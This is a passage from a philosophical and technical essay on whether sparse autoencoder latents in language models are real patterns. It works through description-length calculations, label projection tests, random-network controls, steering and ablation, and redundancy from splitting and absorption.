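Millière also discusses the worry that, with a complicated enough mapping, one can say that any network carries out any algorithm. He would allow only fairly simple mappings and require the algorithm to predict the effects of new interventions. Futrell and Mahowald likewise warn that an overly expressive interpretability model can find structure that isn't there. A latent's firing rule is a weighted sum with a threshold, which is about as simple as a mapping can be. But a dictionary with 131,072 latents, the largest that Bricken and colleagues trained, has many chances to contain a coincidental match.

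The natural first choice for D is the activations at the layer on which the autoencoder was trained, because the latents are supposed to describe them. The outputs that follow an intervention make a good second dataset. Ladyman gives tectonic plates as one example of agreement between different kinds of measurement. Geologists proposed plates to explain rocks and fossils, and the theory won acceptance after measurements of magnetism on the ocean floor. Activations cause outputs, so the two are less independent than fossils and magnetism, and agreement between them is weaker evidence.

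### How little the original clause excludes

Suppose the data D is a million activation vectors of 512 numbers each, at 8 bits per number, or 512 MB in total. In Suñé and Martínez's restatement of Ladyman and Ross's redundancy clause, a pattern P fails only if a simpler string yields all of D. A latent takes up about a kilobyte, so it would fail only if a string shorter than that reproduced 512 MB of irregular numbers exactly. Almost certainly no such string exists, however bad the latent is. A latent with 10 MB of noise attached would also pass.

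A longer string yields all of D, because the network's weights and the input text determine every activation if the software and rounding stay the same. A small model with 10 million weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 20 MB, and a million tokens (words or parts of words), at 16 bits each, add 2 MB. So about 22 MB is enough to produce all 512 MB of D. But this string can exclude only candidates more complex than itself, so it can't exclude a whole dictionary of 4,096 latents, which takes up only about 4 MB including the firing rules.

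Suñé and Martínez's repair removes the latent with noise attached, because the latent without the noise carries the same information. But it doesn't give us a way to measure how much information a latent carries.

### A length that can be calculated

Code lengths computed from probabilities are a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for something with probability p. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives the string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵. The grammatical sentence therefore takes about 55 bits and the ungrammatical string about 49, because the sentence uses rarer words. A total length depends on everything that affects the probability. To find what one pattern contributes, we have to compare the lengths from two codes that differ only in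 whether they use it.

Like Dennett's account of the bars, a description that uses a sparse autoencoder has to include corrections. Its total length is:

$$L = L_{\text{dict}} + \sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\log_2\binom{m}{k_t} + b\,k_t + E_t\right]$$

L_dict is the number of bits for the decoder directions. For each of the N activation vectors, the first term in the brackets is the number of bits needed to say which k_t of the m latents are active. The next term counts b bits for the strength of each active latent, and E_t is the number of bits for the remaining error. If k_t varies, specifying it takes a few more bits. The formula omits the encoder because one can rebuild the vectors without it, but anyone who wants to apply the latents to new vectors has to count it too.

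Suppose that the numbers in the vectors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that we round them to the nearest sixteenth. A code that uses only the bell curve takes log₂ 16 + 2.05, or about 6.05 bits per number. That is 3,096 bits per vector instead of 4,096, and this saving doesn't depend on features, so 3,096 is the fairer baseline. Now suppose that a dictionary of 4,096 latents, with 20 active at a time, accounts for three quarters of the variance. The errors then have a standard deviation of 0.5, so each takes one bit less to encode, and together they take 2,584 bits per vector. It takes 179 bits to say which latents are active and another 160 to give their strengths at 8 bits each. The total is 2,923 bits, which saves 173 bits per vector. Storing the directions takes 4,096 × 512 × 8 bits, or about 16.8 million, so the dictionary makes the whole description shorter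 only after about 97,000 vectors.

We can use the same sum to choose how many latents should be active. Describing 40 active latents and their strengths takes 641 bits, compared with 339 bits for 20. Using 40 shortens the total description only if it cuts the unexplained variance from 25% to below 11%. In ordinary training, the researcher instead sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity by choosing the size of the sparsity penalty.

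Rounding to the nearest thirty-second instead adds one bit per number with or without the dictionary, so the dictionary still saves about 173 bits per vector, as long as 8 bits are enough for the strengths and directions. The percentage saved changes, so it is better to report the difference in bits.

We can do a similar calculation for a single latent by leaving it out. Suppose it is active on one vector in a thousand. Recording when it is and isn't active takes about 11.4 bits per activation, and recording its strength takes 8 more. If we leave it out, the squared error on each vector where it is active rises by about the square of its strength s, and the record of errors grows by s²/(2σ² ln 2) bits, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. With s = 4 and σ = 0.5, this is 46 bits. Including the latent therefore saves about 27 bits per activation, so it takes 153 activations, or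 153,000 vectors, to offset the 4,096 bits needed to record its direction. Below a strength of about 2.6, recording an activation takes more bits than it saves. A proper comparison should also let the other latents adjust, because they may be able to reconstruct part of what the missing latent contributed.

### Bits or computing time

The dictionary beats the raw record in this example, but the weights and the text beat the dictionary easily.

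| Description of a million vectors | Length | Steps to recover the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 512 MB | about 500 million |
| Dictionary, strengths and errors | 367 MB | about 10 billion |
| Weights and text | 22 MB | about 10 trillion |

The steps are rough counts of the numbers copied or multiplied. For the weights and text, I assume one multiplication per weight per token.

Under the repaired definition, only a simpler pattern can make a latent dispensable. The weights and text can't, because they take up 22 MB and the latent takes up a kilobyte. But features are not the shortest description of the activations. Any saving they offer over the network itself is in computing time, just as someone who knows about gliders can skip the 400 million cell updates that Conway's rule would take.

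The dictionary takes a thousand times fewer steps than the network, but only if we already have the strengths. Normally the encoder computes them from the activations, which we get by running the network. Features save time if we can find the strengths another way, such as by checking for Korean characters, or if the active latents let us predict the output without running the remaining layers.

Suñé and Martínez replace logical depth with Kolmogorov complexity, which matters for activations. Unlike the shallow strings in their examples, activations are probably deep, because their shortest description seems to take trillions of steps to unpack. Two candidate features could carry the same information about the activations but differ enormously in how much computation they save. A researcher who counts bits should therefore also report the number of steps.

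### Whether everything in the data is a pattern

McAllister would not accept any of these measures as a test of what is real. He thinks that if any pattern in data is real, all of them are. His main argument is that the world produces the whole of a dataset, so something in the world must have produced any component we pick out. Otherwise, he says, the dataset as a whole would be undetermined. His example is the height of the sea's surface. The earth's rotation makes the sea about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. Uneven gravity makes it about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents, winds and differences in water density produce smaller variations, such as the 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Someone studying one of these patterns treats the others as part of the noise.

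McAllister is right about noise, and his point applies to dictionaries. The weights and the text completely determine the activations, so the error a dictionary leaves isn't random, and another dictionary might find features in it. He mentions astronomers who ignored the lines that atmospheric ozone left in their records of starlight. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

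But it doesn't follow that every component has a cause of its own. If I pay £10 for a book, I can write the price as £1,000 minus £990, but nothing corresponds to the £1,000. The causes determine only the total. In the same way, we can write any activation vector as some multiple of a random direction plus a remainder. Counting bits distinguishes a random direction from a good latent. A random direction accounts for about 1/512 of the variance on average, so subtracting the component along it shortens the record of errors by only about 0.7 bits per vector, while recording its strength takes 8 bits.

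McAllister also argues that how well a pattern compresses a dataset depends on the noise as much as on the pattern. An experimenter could leave a real cause in place and change everything around it until a bogus pattern compressed the data better. The Korean latent, for example, saves nothing if the text contains no Korean. Ladyman and Ross can answer half of this objection, since P has to pass for only one dataset. The more serious half is that if people may arrange D however they like, they can find a dataset to suit any P, like the random string written twice.

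One could reply that D must have been collected to find something out, not to make P look good. McAllister rules out such replies by saying that a criterion for what is real must not depend on investigators' choices or interests. For the same reason, he would have to reject Williams and colleagues' view that we should judge ways of dividing up a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts.

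I think the rule is too strict about D. Choosing a dataset amounts to choosing a question, and once we have chosen the dataset, nobody's interests affect whether a latent shortens it. The rule should restrict the order of the choices, not people's motives. If a researcher fixes the network, layer, text source and rounding before looking at the latent, and then tests on vectors the autoencoder wasn't trained on, they can't fit D to P. This restriction rules out the random string written twice, because its author had to have P before making D.

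The result is relative to those choices: the latent is a real pattern in that layer's activations on that kind of text. Ladyman and Ross would call it real without qualification if it passed the test for even one dataset, but the qualified claim is more useful because we can tell from it where to expect the feature again.

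## Testing whether a feature projects to new inputs

To test whether a latent projects, a researcher writes down its firing rule, direction and label, then chooses text that was not used to train the dictionary or write the label. The researcher predicts where in the new text the latent will fire, meaning where its strength will be above zero. A harder task is to predict how the network's output will change when someone switches the latent on or off.

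The rule and the direction can fail to project even if the latent has no label. The latent in the earlier calculation saved about 27 bits per activation. If it saves about as much on new vectors, the rule and the direction project. If new text activates it only weakly, using it may take more bits than it saves. This check doesn't show what the latent is about, so most published tests concern the label.

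### Predicting where a latent fires

In the usual automated test, a language model reads some examples on which a latent fired and writes a label. Another model reads the label and guesses whether the latent fires on further examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a careful version that draws the examples for writing and testing labels from separate sets of articles, each set about 500,000 tokens long. The labelling model sees up to ten of the strongest activations and five from each quarter of the range of strengths, so the label doesn't depend only on extreme cases. The test includes up to 50 examples where the latent fires, 50 random ones where it doesn't, and up to 50 harder ones where it doesn't fire but a latent with a similar decoder direction does. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's.

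*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measures how repeatable such scores are. Chanin ran the automated test from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, five times on one dictionary of about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Single-run scores for two dictionaries therefore need to differ by about 0.016 before the difference means much. The test is fairly precise, but as Chanin notes, an arbitrary function of the latents would also be repeatable. An average over many latents is also weak evidence about any one of them.

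For a single latent, we can measure projection in bits. Here is an invented example. A latent has the label "dosage units", and the researcher turns the label into a list of ten tokens, such as "mg" and "ml", so that a computer can apply it. At 16 bits per token, the list takes 160 bits. On a million held-out tokens of medical text, the latent fires on 1,000. Let H(p) be the cost per token, in bits, of recording yes or no when a fraction p of the answers are yes:

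$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Recording where the latent fires without using the label takes 1,000,000 × H(0.001), or about 11,400 bits. The list marks 1,200 tokens, and the latent fires on 800 of them. Anyone who has the text and the list can find the marked tokens, so the record only has to say which of these fire and which of the others do:

$$1{,}200\,H\!\left(\tfrac{800}{1{,}200}\right) + 998{,}800\,H\!\left(\tfrac{200}{998{,}800}\right) \approx 1{,}100 + 2{,}750 = 3{,}850$$

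The label saves about 7,550 bits and takes 160 to state. Most of the remaining 3,850 bits are needed for the 200 activations that the list missed.

Now suppose the researcher tries a second corpus, a million tokens of recipes. The latent fires on 300 tokens and the list marks 500, but only 30 tokens are in both sets. The label reduces the number of bits needed to record where the latent fires from about 3,940 to 3,750. This saves 190 bits, barely more than are needed to state the label. If the marks and the activations were unrelated, we would expect only 0.15 coincidences, so 30 is 200 times the number expected by chance. The association would be overwhelmingly significant in a statistical test, although the label is almost useless as a description of where the latent fires in recipes.

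Counting bits also penalises labels that are too broad, which the usual score may not. Suppose another researcher labels the same latent "numbers and measurements". This label marks 20,000 tokens of the medical text, including 900 of the 1,000 where the latent fires. Tests with equal numbers of firing and non-firing examples favour the broad label, because it marks more of the firing tokens and still marks few random non-firing ones.

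| Text and label | Latent fires | Label marks | Both | Bits without label | Bits with label | Accuracy on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, "dosage units" | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 11,400 | 3,850 | 0.90 |
| Medical, "numbers and measurements" | 1,000 | 20,000 | 900 | 11,400 | 6,770 | 0.94 |
| Recipes, "dosage units" | 300 | 500 | 30 | 3,940 | 3,750 | 0.55 |

The broad label has the best balanced score, but the latent fires on fewer than one in twenty of the tokens that fit the label. Harder negative examples, like those in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, would reduce the label's advantage.

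### Coffee and coffins

Sometimes a label fits the examples well but is wrong about the latent. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied published dictionaries for Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta. The dictionaries have about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website where language models have labelled many latents. The label "mentions of coffee and related terms" seemed to fit one latent in layer 18 well. The latent fired on words like "espresso" in English, and on coffee words in German and Japanese translations of the same passage.

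A latent in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee". It fires on the token "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". Another, supposedly for Morocco, fires on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". A latent labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fires on text about a photographer setting the exposure of a picture. A latent for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fires after "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison". It does not fire on the word "coffee" alone.

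In each case the latent has a fairly simple rule, but the label is wrong. The label "the token 'coff'" would have projected to funerals as well as cafés. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so we can't use them to estimate how common failed labels are. The examples do show how easily a label can fail, because coffee comes up far more often than coffins and a sample of the strongest activations may contain no funerals at all. The failure is also easy to miss when testing with random negative examples, since hardly any of them will mention a coffin.

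### Sensitivity

A wrong label can make a good latent look bad, so Tian, Tian and Hu devised a test that doesn't use labels (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025). They collected 15 short passages on which a latent fired and asked a language model to write ten new passages like them. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages on which it fires.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of the 10,000 latents they sampled, 2,061 fired often enough and still fired on shortened passages. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on the usual automated test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

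The latents might have failed to fire because the language model wrote poor imitations. To check, the researchers showed people passages on which the latent had failed to fire, next to genuine examples, without saying which kind of passage each was. The judges rated 79% of the 62 failed passages "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of passages on which the latent had fired. The imitations were therefore good. Ten passages per latent is a small sample, however. If all 1,347 latents fired on 80% of similar text, about 44 would still fire on five or fewer of their ten passages by chance. Almost none would fire on two or fewer, so chance can't explain the 23 that did.

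One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. If a dictionary has one latent for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity penalty favours using only the algebra latent on algebra, so the mathematics latent does not activate there. This may help explain why average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 latents but between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The comparison is uncertain because filtering removed 51% of the latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, and Tian and colleagues think the filtering may favour simple latents.

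Sensitivity measures only missed cases. If all 15 passages mention coffee, the new ones will too, so the layer 29 latent could get a perfect score without the test revealing that it also fires on coffins. A low score can also count against one candidate but not another. For example, it counts against the claim that a latent picks out harmful requests, but not against the latent's firing rule, which may work consistently on a narrower set of requests that nobody has described.

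### Chance discoveries

A researcher who looks through 32,000 latents for one that tracks the sentiment of film reviews will find some that do so by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method. For each latent, the method generates a column of fake activations that have the same correlations with the other latents as the real ones but carry no extra information about sentiment. A classifier learns to predict sentiment from the real and fake columns together. Each latent's score W is the absolute weight on its real column minus the absolute weight on its fake one.

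For a latent unrelated to sentiment, the real column is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of latents with large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many got large positive scores by luck. The method finds the smallest threshold t at which:

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W \le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W \ge t} \le 0.1$$

The procedure keeps the latents that score at or above a threshold t, and on average at most a tenth of these should be false discoveries. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 4,096 review sentences. The threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed, so no more than 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower.

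Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry sentiment information and that the rest are noise or spurious. The second claim doesn't follow, because a latent for Korean or for dosage units should fail a test about film reviews even if it is real. The test also measures what a latent adds to the other 511, so two good latents that carry the same information could both appear unnecessary. The error guarantee depends on knowing how the activations are distributed, and Enkhbayar uses a normal distribution, although activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The reported accuracy of 77.4% is on the same sentences that trained the classifier. Knockoffs protect against selecting latents from a long list that only appear relevant by chance, but finding out whether the selected latents still track sentiment in, say, restaurant reviews requires a test on other text.

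### A network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether good interpretability scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, which are transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on copies of the models that had no useful training. Some copies had their original starting weights, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In one version, they kept only the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input.

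A language model labelled 100 latents sampled from each dictionary. It then read passages with some tokens highlighted and judged whether the highlighting was right for the label. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly highlighted passage above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest network, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlapped at most layers. The gap was wider in small networks, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separate trained from random single-layer networks.

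In a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained network a fresh random vector for each token, so the same word had a different input every time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance. A random network fed ordinary text, by contrast, gives "mg" the same input vector each time, and its fixed random weights turn that vector into much the same activations. An autoencoder can find the resulting direction, and the label "mg" will then predict where the latent fires in new medical text, because of a regularity in the text that the network only passes on.

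Untrained networks may add some sparseness beyond what comes from the text. When Heap and colleagues put structureless noise through a small untrained network, the outputs were almost as easy to describe sparsely as those from structured inputs. This added sparseness could improve an autoencoder's reconstruction score, but it can't account for the good labels, since labels failed when the token vectors were noise.

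By Ladyman and Ross's definition, the "mg" latent may well be a real pattern in the random network's activations, since it projects and can shorten the record. Heap and colleagues similarly say that an autoencoder might faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs. But good predictions on new text don't show that the network learned the feature or uses it. To support that claim, a researcher needs to train a dictionary on a randomised copy of the same network and see how much more the trained network's dictionary offers.

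The usual score missed some differences between random and trained networks. Latents in the random networks tended to fire on one token or a few, and this didn't change much with depth. In trained networks, the activations spread over more kinds of token in later layers. The control therefore casts the most doubt on latents such as "mg" and "coff". A latent that fires on coffee words in three languages is harder to get from random weights, because an untrained network has nothing that links "espresso" to its Japanese equivalent.

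Part of the problem is the scores themselves. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) applied several scores to dictionaries for CLIP, a network that relates images to text, using two image collections whose contents people had already labeled. Scores that matched latents to these labels fell sharply when untrained dictionaries or random activations replaced the trained dictionaries, but another score hardly changed on either collection.

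Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomized parts of the dictionary and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In their most successful version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These dictionaries had an average label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They were still partly trained, since a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, and the encoder trained normally. In a stricter version with a random, frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Even so, a high average label score is poor evidence that the directions are the right ones.

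### Predicting what happens when the latent changes

A researcher can edit a latent in two main ways. Ablation sets its strength to zero, and steering adds to its strength or adds a multiple of its direction to the activation vector. The researcher then puts the edited vector back into the network and records the output. Part of any change comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measures the effect against a run in which the vector passes through the autoencoder unedited.

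A label can predict where a latent fires just by correlating with it, but to predict the results of these editing experiments, it has to imply something about how later layers use the latent's direction. The "mg" latent in a random network fires where its label predicts, but nobody could work out from the label which next words become more likely when someone adds its direction. One would have to run the experiment and record the results, which isn't projection.

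In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues draw the same distinction between information that a researcher can recover from a network and information that the network uses. Their example comes from neuroscience. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the human visual system to tell what category of object somebody is looking at, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it.

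Correlations can even give the wrong sign for a latent's effect. In another invented example, two latents always fire together on ordinary text, with equal strengths a and b, and the network computes the score for some next word as 3b − a. On ordinary text this equals 2a, so a higher a always goes with a higher score. A linear classifier fitted to that text might weight the latents equally and predict a + b. If both strengths are 4, the score is 8. The classifier implies that setting a to zero will lower the score to 4, but the true score rises to 12. More ordinary text would not correct the mistake, because a and b are always equal there.

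Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove for a broad class of output functions that activations generally don't determine the effects of interventions. They then tested predictions of those effects on four model–dictionary pairs. Predictions from classifiers like the one above were typically tens to hundreds of times too large. Among ablations that had any effect, these predictions got the direction of the change right in only 17–35% of cases, which is worse than chance. Predictions from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with small changes in a latent's strength, got the direction right in 91–97% of cases.

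In terms of description length, recording the direction of each change takes one bit if rises and falls are equally common. A rule that is right 94% of the time cuts this to about a third of a bit. But computing a gradient requires running calculations backwards through the network for each input. Someone who has the network can therefore predict the effects, but it remains unclear whether anyone could predict them from the latent's label.

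Steering the coffin latent tests two labels at once, "references to coffee" and "the token 'coff'". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the sentence "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", which it normally continued by writing about a coffin. When they pushed the latent strongly down, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The label "references to coffee" gives no reason to expect any change in a sentence about a funeral, while "the token 'coff'" implies the change they saw. The well-behaved latent in layer 18 did what its label suggests. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" by writing about a margarita, but when the latent was turned up, it wrote about coffee.

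Results can depend on the strength of the edit. Slightly increasing a tennis latent changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase changed it to tennis. A prediction should therefore specify the strength in advance, or a researcher can keep adjusting it until the label looks right. *SAEExplainer* (2026) sets the strength so that each edit changes the output probabilities by a fixed amount. A language model then has to use the label to distinguish texts produced by steering the labelled latent from texts produced by steering two others picked at random.

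An ablation that has no effect is only weak evidence against a latent, because other latents may carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that a language model adopts, reports that switching off one latent rarely changed the behaviour already associated with it. Hu and colleagues add that later components of a network can partly make up for the removal of earlier ones, by amounts that vary from input to input. *Many Are My Names* instead steers in both directions, and accepts an effect only if it appears both when the model always chooses its most likely next word and when it samples.

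*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, can produce a behaviour while bypassing the computation that would normally create the feature. The edited activations may also be unlike any that arise from real text. A positive result shows that the direction can cause the behaviour in that context, but an ablation is still needed to test whether it ordinarily does.

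Intervention scores need controls too. Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries on causal editing, which means changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone, such as the language Parisians speak. Dictionaries with partly random directions did as well as fully trained ones (0.73 against 0.72), while those with completely frozen random directions scored only 0.57–0.62. The method learns which latents to swap from a dictionary of tens of thousands, so the score measures what a well-chosen group of latents can do. Chanin found that scores on two other benchmarks, which switch off hundreds of latents and measure the damage to classifiers, fell as training went on. Neither result shows much about whether a researcher can predict the effect of a single named latent, which is what projection requires.

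### What a grue-like latent would look like

Goodman's "grue" problem is about predicates, and the two labels for the coffin latent are a mild case of it. A latent itself can also be gerrymandered, meaning that it groups cases with nothing relevant in common, but the available text doesn't show this.

Suppose, for example, that a network has one direction for Korean and another for Thai, and that a latent's encoder weights point partly along both. If the training text contains Korean but no Thai, the latent fires only on Korean. The Thai component never causes an error, so training puts no pressure on the weights to remove it. Testing the label "Korean" on a random held-out tenth of that text won't reveal the problem, because the held-out tenth has no Thai either. The test has to include Thai text.

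A firing rule limits how strange such combinations can be, because it depends only on the activation vector. A latent could switch from firing on Korean to firing on Thai in 2050 only if the network represented the date in a suitable direction. A label could describe that switch even if the network didn't represent the date at all.

If the decoder direction combines Thai with Korean, steering the model with it on an English prompt should make both languages more likely, so a researcher could notice the combination without any Thai text. If only the encoder weights combine them, steering shows nothing unusual. On Thai text, though, the latent would fire and add a Korean direction to vectors that have no Korean in them. This would make the reconstruction worse, so the rule and the direction would fail their own test.

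Researchers can also look for odd cases directly. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a method that puts many candidate tokens, one at a time, into a few short template sentences and records how strongly a latent responds. For one latent, the programming keyword "endforeach" produced the strongest response overall, ranking first in five templates and second in the sixth. It appeared nowhere in the activation examples that Neuronpedia listed for that latent, so someone labelling it from those examples would have had no reason to mention the keyword.

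## Testing whether a feature is redundant

A latent can project well and still add nothing to a simpler description. To test for this, a researcher names a simpler rival and measures how many bits it takes to describe the data, first with the rival alone and then with the rival and the latent together. Both totals include the length of the patterns themselves:

$$\text{saving} = L(R) - L(R, P)$$

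Here R is the rival and P is the latent. If the saving is zero or negative, the latent is redundant given that rival. This test is a practical version of the dispensability condition in Suñé and Martínez's repaired definition. It covers only rivals that somebody has thought of. Gładziejewski's comparison of three models for a sixteen-bit string, for example, left out the best one.

### Single words

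The simplest alternative to a feature is a list of tokens. The dosage latent, used again here, fires on 1,000 tokens of the medical text. The list of ten tokens marks 1,200, and the latent fires on 800 of those. This time the data are the activation vectors, and both descriptions can use the text without counting the bits needed to encode it. For simplicity, we assume that every firing has a strength of 4, so each one again saves 46 bits in encoding the errors.

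The rival adds the latent's direction wherever the list marks a token. A third of these additions are mistakes, so the best amount to add is two thirds of 4, and the rival saves about 24,600 bits. The latent saves 46,200 bits on errors, but someone who has the list needs another 3,850 bits to record exactly where the latent fires, which leaves 42,300. This is about 17,700 bits more than the rival saves, so the latent is not redundant given the list.

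If the latent fired on exactly the listed tokens, it would save nothing more. Many of the latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks would probably fail this way, since they fire on one or a few tokens. But the list makes only the firing rule redundant. The rival still uses the latent's direction, so the layer still represents "mg" and "ml" partly along one line.

### Broader latents

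A broader latent may also make a feature redundant. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Bricken and colleagues in which one latent for base64 (a way of writing any data as letters and digits) became three in a larger dictionary. Researchers call this splitting. Whether the narrow latents are redundant depends on how much they add to a description that already includes the broad one.

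Suppose that a tenth of the vectors on which a Korean latent fires come from news, and that the news vectors also extend some distance s along a direction of their own. Specifying which Korean vectors are news takes about 4.7 bits per news vector, and recording s takes another 8. A separate news latent therefore saves bits when s is above about 2.1, not counting the bits needed to store its direction. The threshold was 2.6 for a latent that could fire anywhere in the text. It is slightly lower for a narrow latent because knowing where the broad latent fires leaves fewer positions to choose from.

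Sometimes the dictionary has no latent for the broad rival. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general, although the general category may be the one that affects the network's behaviour. To test the broad rival, a researcher has to build a latent for it, for instance by averaging the directions of the narrow ones.

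### Absorption

In other cases the broad latent exists but fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature. *A is for Absorption* (2024), by David Chanin and colleagues, demonstrates this in a toy model with four known features, one of which (the child) can occur only when another (the parent) does. The autoencoder learned the two independent features perfectly, but its latent for the parent fired only when the child was absent, and its latent for the child pointed along the sum of the parent's and child's directions. The paper also proves that this arrangement lowers the training loss.

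The sparsity penalty causes this, as it caused the merged entry in the two-neuron example. When two directions at right angles are each present with strength 1, a single latent along their sum needs a strength of only √2 (about 1.41), while two separate latents need a total of 2. The encoder can keep the parent latent off when both directions are present by scoring each vector on the parent's direction minus the child's, which gives 1 for the parent alone and 0 for both together.

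Absorption doesn't always increase description length. With or without it, the dictionary has to encode whether each vector contains neither feature, only the parent, or both, and with an ideal code this takes the same number of bits. When the child occurs, the dictionary with absorption encodes one strength instead of two, which saves 8 bits. It loses accuracy if the two strengths vary independently. If both have the same average and a standard deviation of τ, the merged latent leaves an average squared error of τ². With our usual figures, encoding the extra error takes more than 8 bits once τ is above about 1.7. So absorption can be a good way to describe the activations, but it always makes the parent's label inaccurate, as when a latent labelled "mathematics" doesn't activate on algebra.

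Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, works out when a whole family of features, such as apple, banana and pear, will collapse into one shared direction. Suppose that k members of a family are present, that each has a part of its own of size α, and that the penalty is λ for every active latent. One shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of kα². Separate latents cost kλ and leave no error. The shared latent is cheaper when λ exceeds

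$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

By choosing λ, the researcher therefore partly decides whether the dictionary has a latent for fruit or latents for apples and bananas. Counting bits removes this choice. At the earlier figure of 19.4 bits per activation, the equivalent λ is about 6.7, and two co-occurring members should merge if α is below about 1.8.

Zhang tested whether the trade-off shapes real dictionaries by comparing parent and child directions in dictionaries for Pythia-160m, using word families from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The gaps followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations of −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On families not used to choose the statistic, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91, and none of 500 randomised sets of siblings matched them. These results support the general account but don't locate the boundary.

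Researchers can also test for absorption directly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a classifier to find up to ten latents that best predict whether a word starts with a given letter. Full absorption occurs when all of these are inactive on a word that does start with that letter, and some other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation along the letter's direction. That latent then represents the letter in place of the broad latent, so a fair comparison has to count those cases toward the broad latent.

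Dictionaries that are too small cause a different problem, called hedging. In an experiment in *Feature Hedging* (2025), a dictionary had one latent for a parent feature and its child. The latent mixed the two, and its cosine similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent. The mixture reconstructs the activations better than the parent's direction would, even though the data contain no mixed feature, so only a comparison with two latents can show that the mixture is unnecessary. Comparing the encoder with the decoder helps to identify hedging, which mixes the child into both about equally, whereas absorption affects them differently.

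A Matryoshka autoencoder makes the comparison with a broad latent easier. It trains several nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones must reconstruct the activations without the rest. In the toy model of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the parent latent kept firing alongside its children, but in an ordinary autoencoder it did not. If the parent stays on, a researcher can measure what each child adds to it without first repairing the parent.

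### Latents made from other latents

Leask and colleagues tested latents for redundancy against a whole smaller dictionary. They worked mainly with eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried something that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the latent duplicated something already in the smaller dictionary. Latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 mostly improved the reconstruction.

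One latent in a dictionary of 1,536 fires on "make sure". Its nearest matches in the smallest dictionary, which has 768 latents, had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's squared error was 3.29 on inputs where the latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the larger dictionary. The latent therefore isn't redundant given the smaller dictionary. Similarly, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents had no close match in the smaller one.

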